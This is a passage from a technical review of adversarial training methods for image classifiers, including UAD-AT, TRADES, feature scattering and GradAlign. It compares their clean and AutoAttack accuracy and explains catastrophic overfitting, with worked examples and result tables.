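Clean accuracy rose on all three datasets, but AutoAttack accuracy rose clearly only on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, UIAT led by 2.4 points under PGD-20, but most of that lead disappeared under AutoAttack. The two methods differ in more than the target, since UIAT applies the cross-entropy to the attacked image and TRADES applies it to the clean one.

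The later method DHAT also takes high-confidence targets from inverse adversaries, but tries to correct their tendency to rely on the image's background. On ImageNet at 4/255, AutoAttack accuracy was 35.0 per cent for TRADES, 36.1 for UIAT and 36.7 for DHAT, so UIAT's better targets added 1.1 points and DHAT's correction another 0.6.

UAD-AT uses a simpler inverse adversary, the benign reference. It takes one step down the loss for each image:

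$$\check{x} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x - \alpha' \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y))\big)$$

The step size $\alpha'$ is 8/255, as large as the radius, so a single step moves nearly every pixel value to the edge of the ball. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.30 on the clean image, which corresponds to a logit gap of −0.85, and the step raises the gap by 1.5. The probability rises to 0.66, so the target now favors the correct class. If the gap were −3, the same step would raise the probability only to 0.18. The benign reference therefore corrects the target only where the network was already close to the right answer.

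Comparing the attacked image with a benign reference instead of the clean image may also make the invariance requirement stricter. The attacked image and the reference can lie on opposite sides of the clean image, up to 16/255 apart, so the penalty can require equal predictions over twice the distance. But the penalty no longer includes the clean prediction, so the direct pressure that lowered clean confidence in the TRADES example now acts on the benign reference. This may be why methods of this kind gain clean accuracy.

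### Why ten refinement steps did worse than one

More refinement steps did not help, even though they should make the target correct more often. In the 2024 paper on UAD-AT, AutoAttack accuracy was 51.94 per cent with one step and 51.14 per cent with ten. The revision, EvoUAD-AT, shows the same pattern.

| Refinement steps | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
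| 1 | 86.83 | 52.02 | 3.97 |
| 3 | 86.34 | 51.87 | 4.58 |
| 5 | 86.36 | 51.80 | 4.92 |
| 10 | 86.18 | 51.11 | 5.86 |

The differences between one, three and five steps are small enough to be chance, but the drop at ten steps is larger than the usual variation between runs. This drop probably occurs because long refinement makes the target too confident. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had warned that inverse adversaries can overfit towards extremely high predictions. To prevent this, they added a term to the inverse attack that keeps the inverse adversary's features close to the clean image's and away from the attacked image's.

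The formula for the penalty shows what an overconfident target does. With two classes, a target of $p$ and an attacked prediction of $q$, the divergence is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

At $p = 0.9$ the expression is lowest when $q$ is also 0.9, so the penalty doesn't push $q$ any higher. As $p$ approaches 1, the expression approaches $-\ln q$, the cross-entropy on the attacked image that PGD-AT uses as its loss. A target that is almost certain for every image no longer carries information about which images are ambiguous. One step raises the probability of the correct class but keeps some of that information.

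### Matching predictions from resampled features

The first of UAD-AT's two matching losses puts the benign reference into the TRADES formula and resamples the features on both sides. Write $\check{f}'$ and $\hat{f}'$ for the resampled features of the benign and attacked images, and $g$ for the layers that turn features into probabilities. The loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(g(\check{f}')\,\|\,g(\hat{f}')\big),$$

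with $\beta = 4$ on CIFAR-10. Since the target now varies from draw to draw, Dong, Qu and colleagues argue that it avoids the local invariance of a fixed target, and they call the scheme distribution-to-distribution matching.

The loss nevertheless compares one random draw for the benign image with one for the attacked image, which is different from measuring how far apart the two distributions are. Suppose that, for both images, each draw gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 or 0.8, equally often. The two distributions are identical, so any distance between them is zero. But independent draws differ half the time, and the divergence is then 0.092 or 0.105, depending on which image has the higher probability, so the loss averages 0.049.

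The network can remove this remaining loss by giving the same prediction, say 0.7, for every draw. The loss therefore rewards the network for ignoring the noise in its features as well as for treating the two images alike. This smoothing may well help against attacks. But the loss also rewards more invariance than TRADES does, so it's hard to see how the moving target addresses Pang and colleagues' criticism.

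### Matching Gaussian summaries

The second loss leaves out the random draws and compares summaries of the features. For each image, UAD-AT computes the mean activation of every channel and the covariance between channels, which records how they vary together across positions in the image. It treats these as the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a Gaussian and minimises the KL divergence from the attacked image's Gaussian to that of the benign reference. With $D$ channels, this is

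$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathrm{tr}(\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}\check{\Sigma}) - D + (\hat{\mu}-\check{\mu})^{\top}\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}(\hat{\mu}-\check{\mu}) + \ln\frac{\det\hat{\Sigma}}{\det\check{\Sigma}}\Big),$$

where a check marks the benign image and a hat the attacked one.

With a single channel, suppose the benign activations have mean 0 and variance 1, while the attacked ones have mean 0.5 and variance 2. The trace term is then 1/2, the squared shift in the mean divided by the attacked variance is 0.25/2 = 0.125, and the logarithm is 0.693. The divergence is

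$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 1 + 0.125 + 0.693) \approx 0.16.$$

About 0.06 of this comes from the shifted mean and 0.10 from the larger variance. The order of the two Gaussians matters, since swapping them would give 0.28. In the order UAD-AT uses, a shift in the mean counts for less when the attacked variance is large.

These Gaussians describe variation across positions within one image, not across the adversarial examples that different attack runs would produce, so this loss still compares one benign image with one attacked image. It also ignores where in the image each activation occurs. If a channel responds to the left half of the benign image and the right half of the attacked one, its mean and variance can be the same for both images. The loss on predictions can catch such a change if it alters the output, which is a good reason to use both losses.

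Using the full covariance limits which layers the loss can apply to. After the second block of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, there are 128 channels and 256 positions, enough to estimate a covariance matrix that has an inverse. After the fourth block there are normally 512 channels but only 16 positions, so the matrix has no inverse and the loss can't be computed. When Dong, Qu and colleagues tested deeper layers, they presumably simplified the covariance or added a small constant to its diagonal. The published objective for UAD-AT lists the prediction loss twice and omits the statistics loss, almost certainly by mistake.

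During training, UAD-AT uses one set of batch normalisation layers for attacked images and another for clean and benign images. At test time it discards the first set, so all inputs, including attacked images, pass through layers that handled only clean and benign images in training. Matching the feature statistics could make this switch less harmful, but the separate layers could also account for some of the gain on clean images.

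In the revision's ablation, adding the benign reference and its associated matching raised clean accuracy by about a point, but raised AutoAttack accuracy only when gradient alignment was also used. That comparison does not separate the effect of the better target from that of the statistics loss. The revision does vary $\lambda_1$, which appears to be the weight on the statistics loss. AutoAttack accuracy was highest at $\lambda_1 = 1$ and clean accuracy at $\lambda_1 = 1.5$.

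### Matching whole batches

Earlier methods compared batches of images instead of pairs. In 2019, Song and colleagues used an idea from domain adaptation, which helps a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as photographs, work on another, such as drawings. They treated clean images and single-step adversarial examples as the two domains and trained the network to make the mean and covariance of its logits similar for both, a technique known as moment matching.

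Matching batches is a weaker requirement than matching each image with its own attacked version. Suppose a batch contains one cat and one dog, both classified correctly when clean. If the attack swaps their logits, the network calls the cat a dog and the dog a cat. The mean and covariance of the logits stay the same, so the matching loss is zero even though both attacked predictions are wrong. Moment matching therefore also needs labels, and Song and colleagues added a term that draws together the logits of clean and attacked images of the same class.

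*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) instead uses a distance between batches in the attack. The attack perturbs the images within the usual radius to move the features of the whole batch as far as possible from the clean ones. The distance is the optimal transport cost, the same idea as the Wasserstein distance, and the cost of matching two feature vectors increases with the angle between them. The network then trains on the perturbed images with the cross-entropy loss.

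Optimal transport can match a clean image with any attacked image in the batch. Suppose an attack moves image A's features to a point with a transport cost of 0.6 from their original position but only 0.2 from clean image B's features, and moves B's features towards A's in the same way. Pairing each clean image with its own attacked version gives an average cost of 0.6, but optimal transport pairs each with the other's attacked version, which gives 0.2. An attack that maximises the optimal transport distance therefore gains little by swapping two images' features, even though the swap might cause two errors. It gains more by scattering the batch's features into regions that no clean image occupies.

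Zhang and Wang wanted such an attack because it takes the relations between images into account and doesn't use the labels. An attack that uses labels can leave a pattern that reveals the correct class, so the network may learn to classify images from the perturbation instead of their content. This problem is called label leaking.

Zhang and Wang's results looked strong. With one attack step per update, a wide residual network reached 90.0 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.5 per cent under PGD-20, compared with 85.7 and 44.9 for PGD-AT. Under a 100-step CW attack it scored 60.6 per cent. Pairing each image only with its own attacked version, with everything else unchanged, lowered accuracy to 57.5 per cent under PGD-20 and 50.6 per cent under CW. They took this as evidence that the matching scheme was important.

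### How feature scattering fared under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test both the published network and the PGD-AT network from Mądry and colleagues. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent at 8/255.

| Attack | Feature scattering | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic PGD, cross-entropy | 64.42 | 44.75 |
| Automatic PGD, targeted logit ratio | 37.29 | 44.28 |
| FAB | 38.48 | 44.75 |
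| Square Attack | 59.12 | 53.10 |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 36.64 | 44.04 |

Feature scattering's accuracy fell 24 points below its reported 60.6 per cent, which put it seven points behind PGD-AT. It had a similar score, 37.4 per cent, on the combined test of six attacks in the paper on adversarial distributions. In the table, Square Attack lowered accuracy more than the gradient attack on the cross-entropy did, which is a warning sign because Square Attack uses no gradients. Zhang and Wang had also tried black-box attacks, but theirs reused examples made for other networks and left accuracy at about 80 per cent or higher.

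*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) traced the overestimate to an imbalance between the gradients for two ways of causing an error, lowering the logit of the correct class and raising that of a wrong one. If the first gradient is much larger, it determines the direction of the attack, even where following the second, which points the opposite way, would have led to an error. The usual checks for gradient masking can miss this problem because the gradients haven't vanished.

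They tested this by splitting the loss into its two parts. On the PGD-AT network, an attack that only raised the strongest wrong logit lowered accuracy less than one that used both parts, as expected from an attack with less information. On feature scattering and three other defences, it lowered accuracy more. Their own attack, Margin Decomposition, starts with one part at a time and then uses the full loss. It lowered the accuracy of six of 17 defences by over two percentage points more than the best single attack tried before.

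Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing as a major cause. Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for the correct class, whereas Zhang and Wang used a smoothing of 0.5, which gives the correct class about half of the probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. The gradient of the cross-entropy suggests why this would weaken an attack. An attack that follows this gradient lowers the correct logit with a weight of $1 - p_y$ and raises each wrong logit with a weight equal to that class's probability. If a network assigns 0.5 to the correct class and about 0.056 to each of nine others, the weight on lowering the correct logit is nine times the weight on raising any one wrong logit. If the runner-up had a probability of 0.4 instead, the weights on lowering the correct logit and raising the runner-up's would be nearly equal.

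An attack aimed at a single wrong class avoids this dispersal. When Croce and Hein switched their logit-ratio attack from untargeted to targeted, feature scattering's accuracy fell from 49.0 to 37.3 per cent, while the PGD-AT network's accuracy fell by less than two points.

The re-evaluation also undermines the case for optimal transport, because Zhang and Wang compared their matching schemes only under FGSM, PGD and CW. The scheme that scored 13 points higher under PGD-20 may have made the network more robust, or it may only have made the network's gradients more misleading.

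## What does aligning input gradients do?

Gradient alignment trains a network so that the input gradient of the loss is nearly the same at two nearby inputs, which makes the loss between them closer to linear. If the loss is linear, even a single-step attack finds the worst perturbation. Alignment therefore helps most in training with single-step attacks, where it can prevent the network from suddenly losing all its robustness. UAD-AT combines alignment with a ten-step attack, where alignment is less necessary.

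### Slope and curvature

Take an image with one pixel, whose value moves by $d$. Near the clean image, the loss is roughly

$$L(d) = L(0) + g\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,d^2,$$

where $g$ is the slope and $h$ the curvature. The gradient at $d$ is $g + hd$, so it differs from the gradient at the clean image by $hd$. The slope cancels out. A penalty on this difference therefore reduces curvature and leaves the slope alone, whereas a penalty on the size of the gradient at the clean image reduces the slope and ignores curvature.

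Suppose the attacker may move the pixel by up to 0.1. Loss A has $g = 4$ and $h = 0$, so one step of 0.1 uphill raises it by 0.4, the most any attack could achieve. Loss B has $g = 1$ and $h = -30$. It peaks at $d = 0.033$, 0.017 above its value at the clean image, and then falls. A step of 0.1 overshoots the peak and ends 0.05 below the starting loss. Loss A is more dangerous, but single-step training can find its worst point and reduce the danger. The single step misses the worst point of loss B, and alignment would reduce the curvature that causes the miss.

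With many pixels, $g$ becomes a vector and $h$ a matrix $H$ of second derivatives, and a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by $H\delta$. One can compare the gradients before and after the perturbation by the cosine of the angle between them, which measures only direction, or by the length of their difference. If the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2), the cosine is 0.98. If it changes from (1, 0) to (1.2, 0), the cosine is 1 because the direction stays the same. The length of the difference is 0.2 in both cases.

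### How single-step training collapses

Training on FGSM examples takes two gradient computations per update, one for the attack and one for the weights, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a typical case on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. Within one epoch, the average cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point within that radius fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

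After the collapse, the single step no longer finds harmful perturbations, so the network trains on nearly harmless ones. Some of the perturbed images have a lower loss than the clean image, as in the example of loss B. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these images abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear before the collapse.

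The network can fit the length of the step as well as its direction. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of various lengths. The network, trained with steps of 8/255, classified images well at 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255, even though a smaller step should be easier to resist.

#### Does random variation prevent it?

Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced RS-FGSM in 2020, which starts the single step from a random point in the ball. They suggested that the random start helps because it makes the adversarial examples more diverse. This explanation is close to the argument for training on distributions, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested it. They ran ten-step PGD and pushed every pixel value to one end of its permitted range, so that training used only the corners of the ball. The network reached 50.6 per cent robust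 accuracy, against 50.5 per cent for ordinary PGD training. Training therefore did not need points inside the ball if the attack found good corners.

They attribute the benefit of the random start to shorter perturbations. With the recommended step of 10/255 and clipping at 8/255, a typical pixel value moves by about 7/255, and curvature affects the attack less when the perturbation is shorter. With early stopping in all cases, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did about as well as RS-FGSM (45.4 per cent accuracy against 45.6), while FGSM with the full step reached 36.4 per cent. However, shorter steps only raise the radius at which training fails. On CIFAR-10, RS-FGSM works up to a radius of 9/255, compared with 6/255 for plain FGSM, but its accuracy is zero at 10/255.

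### GradAlign

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is a random perturbation drawn uniformly from the $\ell_\infty$ ball. The penalty is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It doesn't depend on either gradient's length, so only the adversarial cross-entropy acts to lower a steep loss.

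GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every radius tested, even at 32/255 and in runs of 200 passes. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed at larger radii, so the problem isn't limited to single-step attacks. Adding GradAlign prevented this collapse too and raised two-step PGD's robustness at 16/255.

In a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the failure to one filter. It had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, so a small random perturbation switched many ReLU units on and changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such filters in deep networks.

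Their ImageNet results are less clear-cut. At radii of 2/255 and 4/255, FGSM training never collapsed, so there was no collapse for GradAlign to prevent. At 6/255, RS-FGSM collapsed after three passes while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the usual pattern on CIFAR-10. They lacked the resources to repeat these runs with other random seeds.

GradAlign doesn't prevent robust overfitting. Test robustness still fell slightly when training went beyond 30 passes, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that the two kinds of overfitting are separate problems. This makes sense, since better single-step attacks don't make up for a shortage of training images.

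*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found that, with a simple architecture, keeping the loss close to linear might be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting but was not necessary.

#### The cost of differentiating twice

GradAlign's penalty depends on an input gradient, which comes from a backward pass. Computing the penalty's derivative with respect to the weights therefore requires differentiating through that backward pass, which is called double backpropagation. An ordinary loss depends on the network's output, so one backward pass is enough to compute its derivative.

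A toy loss with one weight and one pixel, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2x^2$, shows the two stages. Differentiating with respect to $x$ gives the input gradient $\theta^2x$, so the gradients at $x$ and $x+d$ differ by $\theta^2d$. To reduce this difference, training requires its derivative with respect to $\theta$, which is $2\theta d$. In a deep network, each stage runs through all the layers. GradAlign took about three times as long as FGSM training on average, which removes much of the speed advantage of a single-step attack.

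### Other penalties on slope and curvature

Earlier regularisers used similar quantities, mostly to replace adversarial training. Gradient-norm penalties reduce the slope of the loss. CURE, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, measures how much the gradient changes, including in size, between an image and a point in the FGSM direction. LLR, from Qin and colleagues, searches the ball for the point where the loss is furthest from linear. This search takes several steps, so LLR needs about as much compute as PGD training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that replacing adversarial training with such penalties had not produced more robust networks.

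*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) applies the idea behind LLR to single-step training. It derives a penalty from the gap between the true loss and its straight-line approximation, and also scales the attack's step size. ELLE (Rocamora et al., 2024) computes its penalty without input gradients. It picks two random points near the image and a third on the line between them, then compares the loss at the third point with the weighted average of the losses at the other two. This takes three forward passes and no double backpropagation.

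The table gives the value of each kind of measure for losses A and B, comparing the clean image with $d = 0.1$. The last row uses the midpoint as the third point.

| Measure | Loss A (steep, straight) | Loss B (gentle, curved) | Contains an input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient at the clean image | 4 | 1 | yes |
| One minus the cosine of the two gradients | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Size of the difference between the gradients | 0 | 3 | yes |
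| Error of the straight-line approximation | 0 | 0.15 | yes |
| Gap between the midpoint loss and the average of the ends | 0 | 0.04 | no |

Only the gradient-norm penalty ranks A as worse than B. In one dimension, the cosine changes only when the gradient reverses direction. If $h$ were −5 instead of −30, the gradient would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the second measure would be 0 while the third would be 0.5.

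### Cheaper ways to prevent the collapse

*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) divides the remedies into better starting points for the attack and extra terms in the loss, and argues that both work by making the loss less curved near the image. Later methods are designed to give the same protection without double backpropagation. AAER, for example, detects abnormal adversarial examples and penalises the change in them, with negligible extra computation.

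#### Reusing gradients

SORA gets information about curvature with almost no extra computation. Single-step training already computes an input gradient for the attack. The backward pass that updates the weights can also supply the input gradient at the attacked image if it continues through one more layer. Teymourian and colleagues call the cosine between these two gradients PertAlign. For a small step, one minus this cosine grows with the square of the part of the gradient's change perpendicular to the original gradient. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated, as early as GradAlign's own measure did.

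SORA doesn't penalise curvature. It uses the two gradients to shorten the attack's step where the loss is curved. In one dimension, a trial step of $\alpha$ changes the gradient from $g$ to $g' = g + h\alpha$, and for a loss that curves downwards the peak lies at

$$-\frac{g}{h} = \frac{\alpha}{1 - g'/g}.$$

For loss B and a trial step of 0.02, $g'$ is 0.4, so the formula gives $0.02/0.6 = 0.033$, which is exactly where the loss peaks. SORA averages the ratio over earlier batches, fixes the numerator at 0.02 and caps the step at 16/255. It then draws each pixel value's step at random between zero and the resulting length.

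The differences were largest on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, with networks trained at 8/255. SORA reached 35.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, while AAER and N-FGSM, a version of RS-FGSM with more noise and no clipping, both reached 1.9 per cent. The gaps were much smaller on ImageNet-100, where SORA reached 18.6 per cent, AAER 17.2 and N-FGSM 15.5. The competing methods used a single configuration from earlier work. Teymourian and colleagues also tried tuning them, but found no settings that worked well on both PathMNIST and datasets such as CIFAR-10.

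Their ablation on PathMNIST agrees with the experiment on the corners of the ball. Removing the random step lengths barely changed accuracy under ten-step PGD, from 45.6 to 45.4 per cent, while removing the calculated step length reduced it to 17.2 per cent. Choosing the perturbation well therefore mattered far more than varying it. On CIFAR-10, however, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so the calculation rarely affected training.

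SORA also trains on a wider set of images than the usual threat model allows. The random start can move a pixel value by 8/255 and the step by another 16/255, and the algorithm clips the result only to the valid pixel range. Part of SORA's robustness may come from these larger perturbations.

#### Restoring earlier weights

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks why training doesn't recover from the collapse. He saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, together with a running average of past weights. In the interval when the collapse occurred, the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while the averaged weights' accuracy stayed at 44 to 46 per cent. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, robustness fell by 69 to 77 per cent, but the training loss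 stayed within 7.5 per cent of its usual level. The loss therefore gives the optimiser little signal to reverse the collapse.

The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, which gave some warning of the collapse. A weak test would have missed the collapse, because accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86 per cent.

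Pan's remedy checks robustness on held-out images after each epoch and restores the averaged weights if robustness has dropped too far. The base method also needs losses that keep predictions on clean and attacked images close. Half of its CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 27.2 per cent on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, it beat the best earlier fast method by 0.5 points and a multi-step baseline by 0.25 points, using about half the baseline's compute. Resetting did not fix plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too.

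Other recent work describes the failure in terms of what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost entirely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network has learned to associate with a particular output. These accounts could all be true, because a network that recognises the attack's pattern would have a sharply curved loss around that pattern.

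### Introspective gradient matching

UAD-AT's third component, introspective gradient matching (IGM), compares the gradient at the benign reference $\check{x}$ with the gradient at the attacked image $\hat{x}$:

$$\big\|\nabla_{\check{x}} L(\check{x}) - \nabla_{\hat{x}} L(\hat{x})\big\|_2.$$

"Introspective" means that both gradients come from the network being trained. Earlier methods matched a small network's gradients to those of a larger, already robust teacher. Dong and colleagues give the gradient-alignment term a weight of 0.05 in the total loss.

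IGM compares gradients at points that are further apart than those GradAlign uses. Its points can differ by up to 16/255 in each pixel value, whereas GradAlign's random perturbation changes a value by 4/255 on average. In the one-dimensional model, where the difference between the gradients is $h$ times the distance, this makes IGM up to four times as sensitive to the same curvature. IGM also compares the size of the gradients, whereas GradAlign compares only their direction.

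IGM depends on the size of the gradients as well as their direction, so it can penalize differences that GradAlign does not. Suppose there are two classes and the gap between the logits changes at a constant rate $w$ across the ball. The cross-entropy's gradient then has size $(1-p_y)\,w$. If $p_y$ is 0.9 at the benign reference and 0.6 at the attacked image, the sizes are $0.1w$ and $0.4w$. The two gradients point the same way, so GradAlign's penalty is zero, but IGM's is $0.3w$. Training can lower this penalty by reducing $w$ or by making the probabilities at the two images more similar. IGM cancels any slope that the loss has at both images, but $w$ still affects the penalty because the cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits.

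IGM thus partly duplicates the effect of UAD-AT's loss on predictions, which also draws the two probabilities together. Any benefit specific to gradient matching would have to come from the remaining curvature, and a ten-step attack can already follow a moderately curved loss. Gradient matching nevertheless raised AutoAttack accuracy in the component ablation.

Double backpropagation adds proportionally less training time here than in GradAlign, because the ten-step attack already takes most of the time. On a ResNet-18, the full 2024 UAD-AT method took 3.93 minutes per pass over CIFAR-10, compared with 3.28 for TRADES. The extra 20 per cent covers everything UAD-AT adds, including double backpropagation.

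### UAD-AT with single-step attacks

Dong and colleagues also added UAD-AT to three single-step methods. A single attack step produces no intermediate images, so the 2024 version estimates the spread of the feature statistics only from earlier passes. They used IGM only with GradAlign, where it replaces the cosine penalty.

The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 without and with UAD-AT. Each network was attacked using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, at the radius used in its training.

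| Method | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 66.69 → 68.95 | 56.36 → 58.99 | 48.24 → 50.15 | 41.54 → 43.08 | 36.92 → 38.95 | 48.4 → 54.9 |
| RS-FGSM | 66.64 → 67.03 | 55.28 → 56.34 | 46.15 → 46.82 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 32.4 → 36.7 |
| GradAlign | 65.74 → 66.86 | 55.25 → 56.31 | 46.57 → 47.22 | 39.85 → 40.37 | 34.82 → 37.33 | 96.0 → 104.2 |

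UAD-AT raised robust accuracy in every case where the network had any robustness. At 8/255 it also raised clean accuracy, by 1.8 points for N-FGSM, 1.1 for RS-FGSM and 2.1 for GradAlign. The tests do not include AutoAttack. Dong and colleagues also do not report variation between runs, so the robust accuracy gains of about 0.65 points for RS-FGSM and GradAlign at 8/255 are less certain than the 1.9-point gain for N-FGSM.

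The results give little support to gradient matching itself. N-FGSM gained more from UAD-AT than GradAlign did at every radius except 12/255, even without IGM. The N-FGSM combination was also more robust than the GradAlign one at all five radii and took about half the time. The GradAlign rows don't isolate IGM's effect, because adding UAD-AT changed the features, the alignment target and the gradient penalty together.

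RS-FGSM takes 32.4 seconds of training time for two gradient computations per image. UAD-AT adds only 4.3 seconds, which is surprising because its benign reference needs a gradient of its own. The method may reuse the attack's gradient for this reference.

RS-FGSM stayed at zero at 10/255 and 12/255 with or without UAD-AT. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the method cannot solve catastrophic overfitting in RS-FGSM, but the revision claims that it substantially mitigates the problem. The table does not support that claim, since the other two methods had not collapsed without UAD-AT. Both versions report the same single-step figures, although the revision replaced random resampling of features with evolutionary search.

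UAD-AT may have failed to prevent RS-FGSM's collapse because it spreads its altered features around those of one attacked image. Once the single-step attack stops finding harmful perturbations, that image is nearly harmless, and small variations of its feature statistics probably are too. IGM targets curvature, the quantity most closely tied to the collapse, but Dong and colleagues did not use it with RS-FGSM. Running RS-FGSM at 10/255 with IGM alone would show whether IGM can prevent the collapse, as GradAlign does.

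## How do these methods compare with standard adversarial training on accuracy and robustness?

On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and no extra data, UAD-AT beats PGD-AT by three percentage points on clean images and by just over four under AutoAttack. With a much larger network and a million synthetic training images, its lead over a plain baseline falls below one point. All the UAD-AT results come from Dong and colleagues, who do not report variation between runs. Robust training can also make a network worse at detecting its own errors, and a 2026 benchmark that measures this does not include UAD-AT.

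### Accuracy without extra data

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 trained and attacked at 8/255. It includes two methods not yet described, HAT and ARoW. HAT adds training examples labelled with the class that an attack produces, to keep the network from learning an unnecessarily wide margin. ARoW is similar to TRADES but penalises less robust images more heavily.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Minutes per pass |
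|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.80 | 47.68 | 2.95 |
| TRADES | 82.45 | 48.88 | 3.28 |
| MART | 82.20 | 48.04 | 3.78 |
| HAT | 84.86 | 48.85 | 4.16 |
| UIAT | 85.01 | 49.11 | 3.13 |
| APT | 83.47 | 50.06 | 4.35 |
| ARoW | 83.46 | 50.29 | 3.56 |
| UAD-AT | 86.78 | 51.94 | 3.93 |
| EvoUAD-AT | 86.83 | 52.02 | 3.97 |

UAD-AT has the highest clean and robust accuracy of the methods published before the revision, which is unusual because improving one usually lowers the other. The revision gains a further 0.08 points under AutoAttack, or eight of the 10,000 test images.

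Training on a distribution does not by itself explain the ranking, because APT, which trains on a distribution of features, scores almost the same as ARoW, which trains on one attacked image at a time. UAD-AT beats ARoW by 1.7 points under AutoAttack and by 3.3 points on clean images.

UAD-AT also keeps its lead under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. Its accuracy drops by 3.8 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, about as much as that of PGD-AT (3.7). The drop is larger for MART (5.9) and UIAT (5.5), so a comparison that used only PGD would have overstated their robustness relative to the other two.

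On other datasets, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. All three below use a ResNet-18. TinyImageNet is a small subset of ImageNet, AA stands for AutoAttack, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AA | SVHN, clean | SVHN, AA | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 57.39 | 23.18 | 92.46 | 46.07 | 43.71 | 14.47 |
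| TRADES | 54.36 | 23.14 | 90.63 | 52.62 | 39.89 | 13.50 |
| APT | 58.27 | 26.02 | 92.32 | 50.26 | 45.91 | 16.82 |
| ARoW | 59.98 | 25.96 | 93.15 | 52.19 | 45.68 | 17.28 |
| UAD-AT | 62.19 | 27.16 | 93.63 | 53.34 | 47.84 | 19.54 |

On SVHN under AutoAttack, UAD-AT leads PGD-AT by 7.3 points but leads TRADES by only 0.7. APT scores 2.4 points below TRADES. Most of UAD-AT's gain over PGD-AT comes from the TRADES loss, which it builds on. On TinyImageNet, UAD-AT's lead over UIAT shrinks from 3.4 points under PGD-20 to 2.1 under AutoAttack. The revision adds results on full ImageNet at 4/255, but that comparison includes neither PGD-AT nor APT, so it does not show the gain over standard adversarial training.

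### Which component raises which accuracy?

Dong and colleagues added the components of UAD-AT to TRADES in stages. "Resampling" is the module that varies the feature statistics, "reference" is the benign reference with its matching losses, and "gradients" is introspective gradient matching. The figures are percentages on CIFAR-10 from the 2024 version.

| Components added to TRADES | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
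|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.45 | 52.21 | 48.88 |
| Resampling | 85.29 | 54.86 | 50.35 |
| Resampling, reference | 86.37 | 55.14 | 50.52 |
| Resampling, gradients | 85.62 | 55.31 | 51.03 |
| All three | 86.78 | 55.70 | 51.94 |

Resampling accounts for 2.8 of the 4.3 points gained in clean accuracy and about half of the 3.1 points gained in robust accuracy. The benign reference mostly helps on clean images, where it adds 1.1 to 1.2 points with or without gradient matching. Gradient matching adds 0.7 points of AutoAttack accuracy without the reference and 1.4 with it, but at most 0.4 points of clean accuracy. In the revision, adding the reference to gradient matching has nearly the same effect, raising clean accuracy from 85.68 to 86.83 per cent and AutoAttack accuracy from 51.15 to 52.02 per cent.

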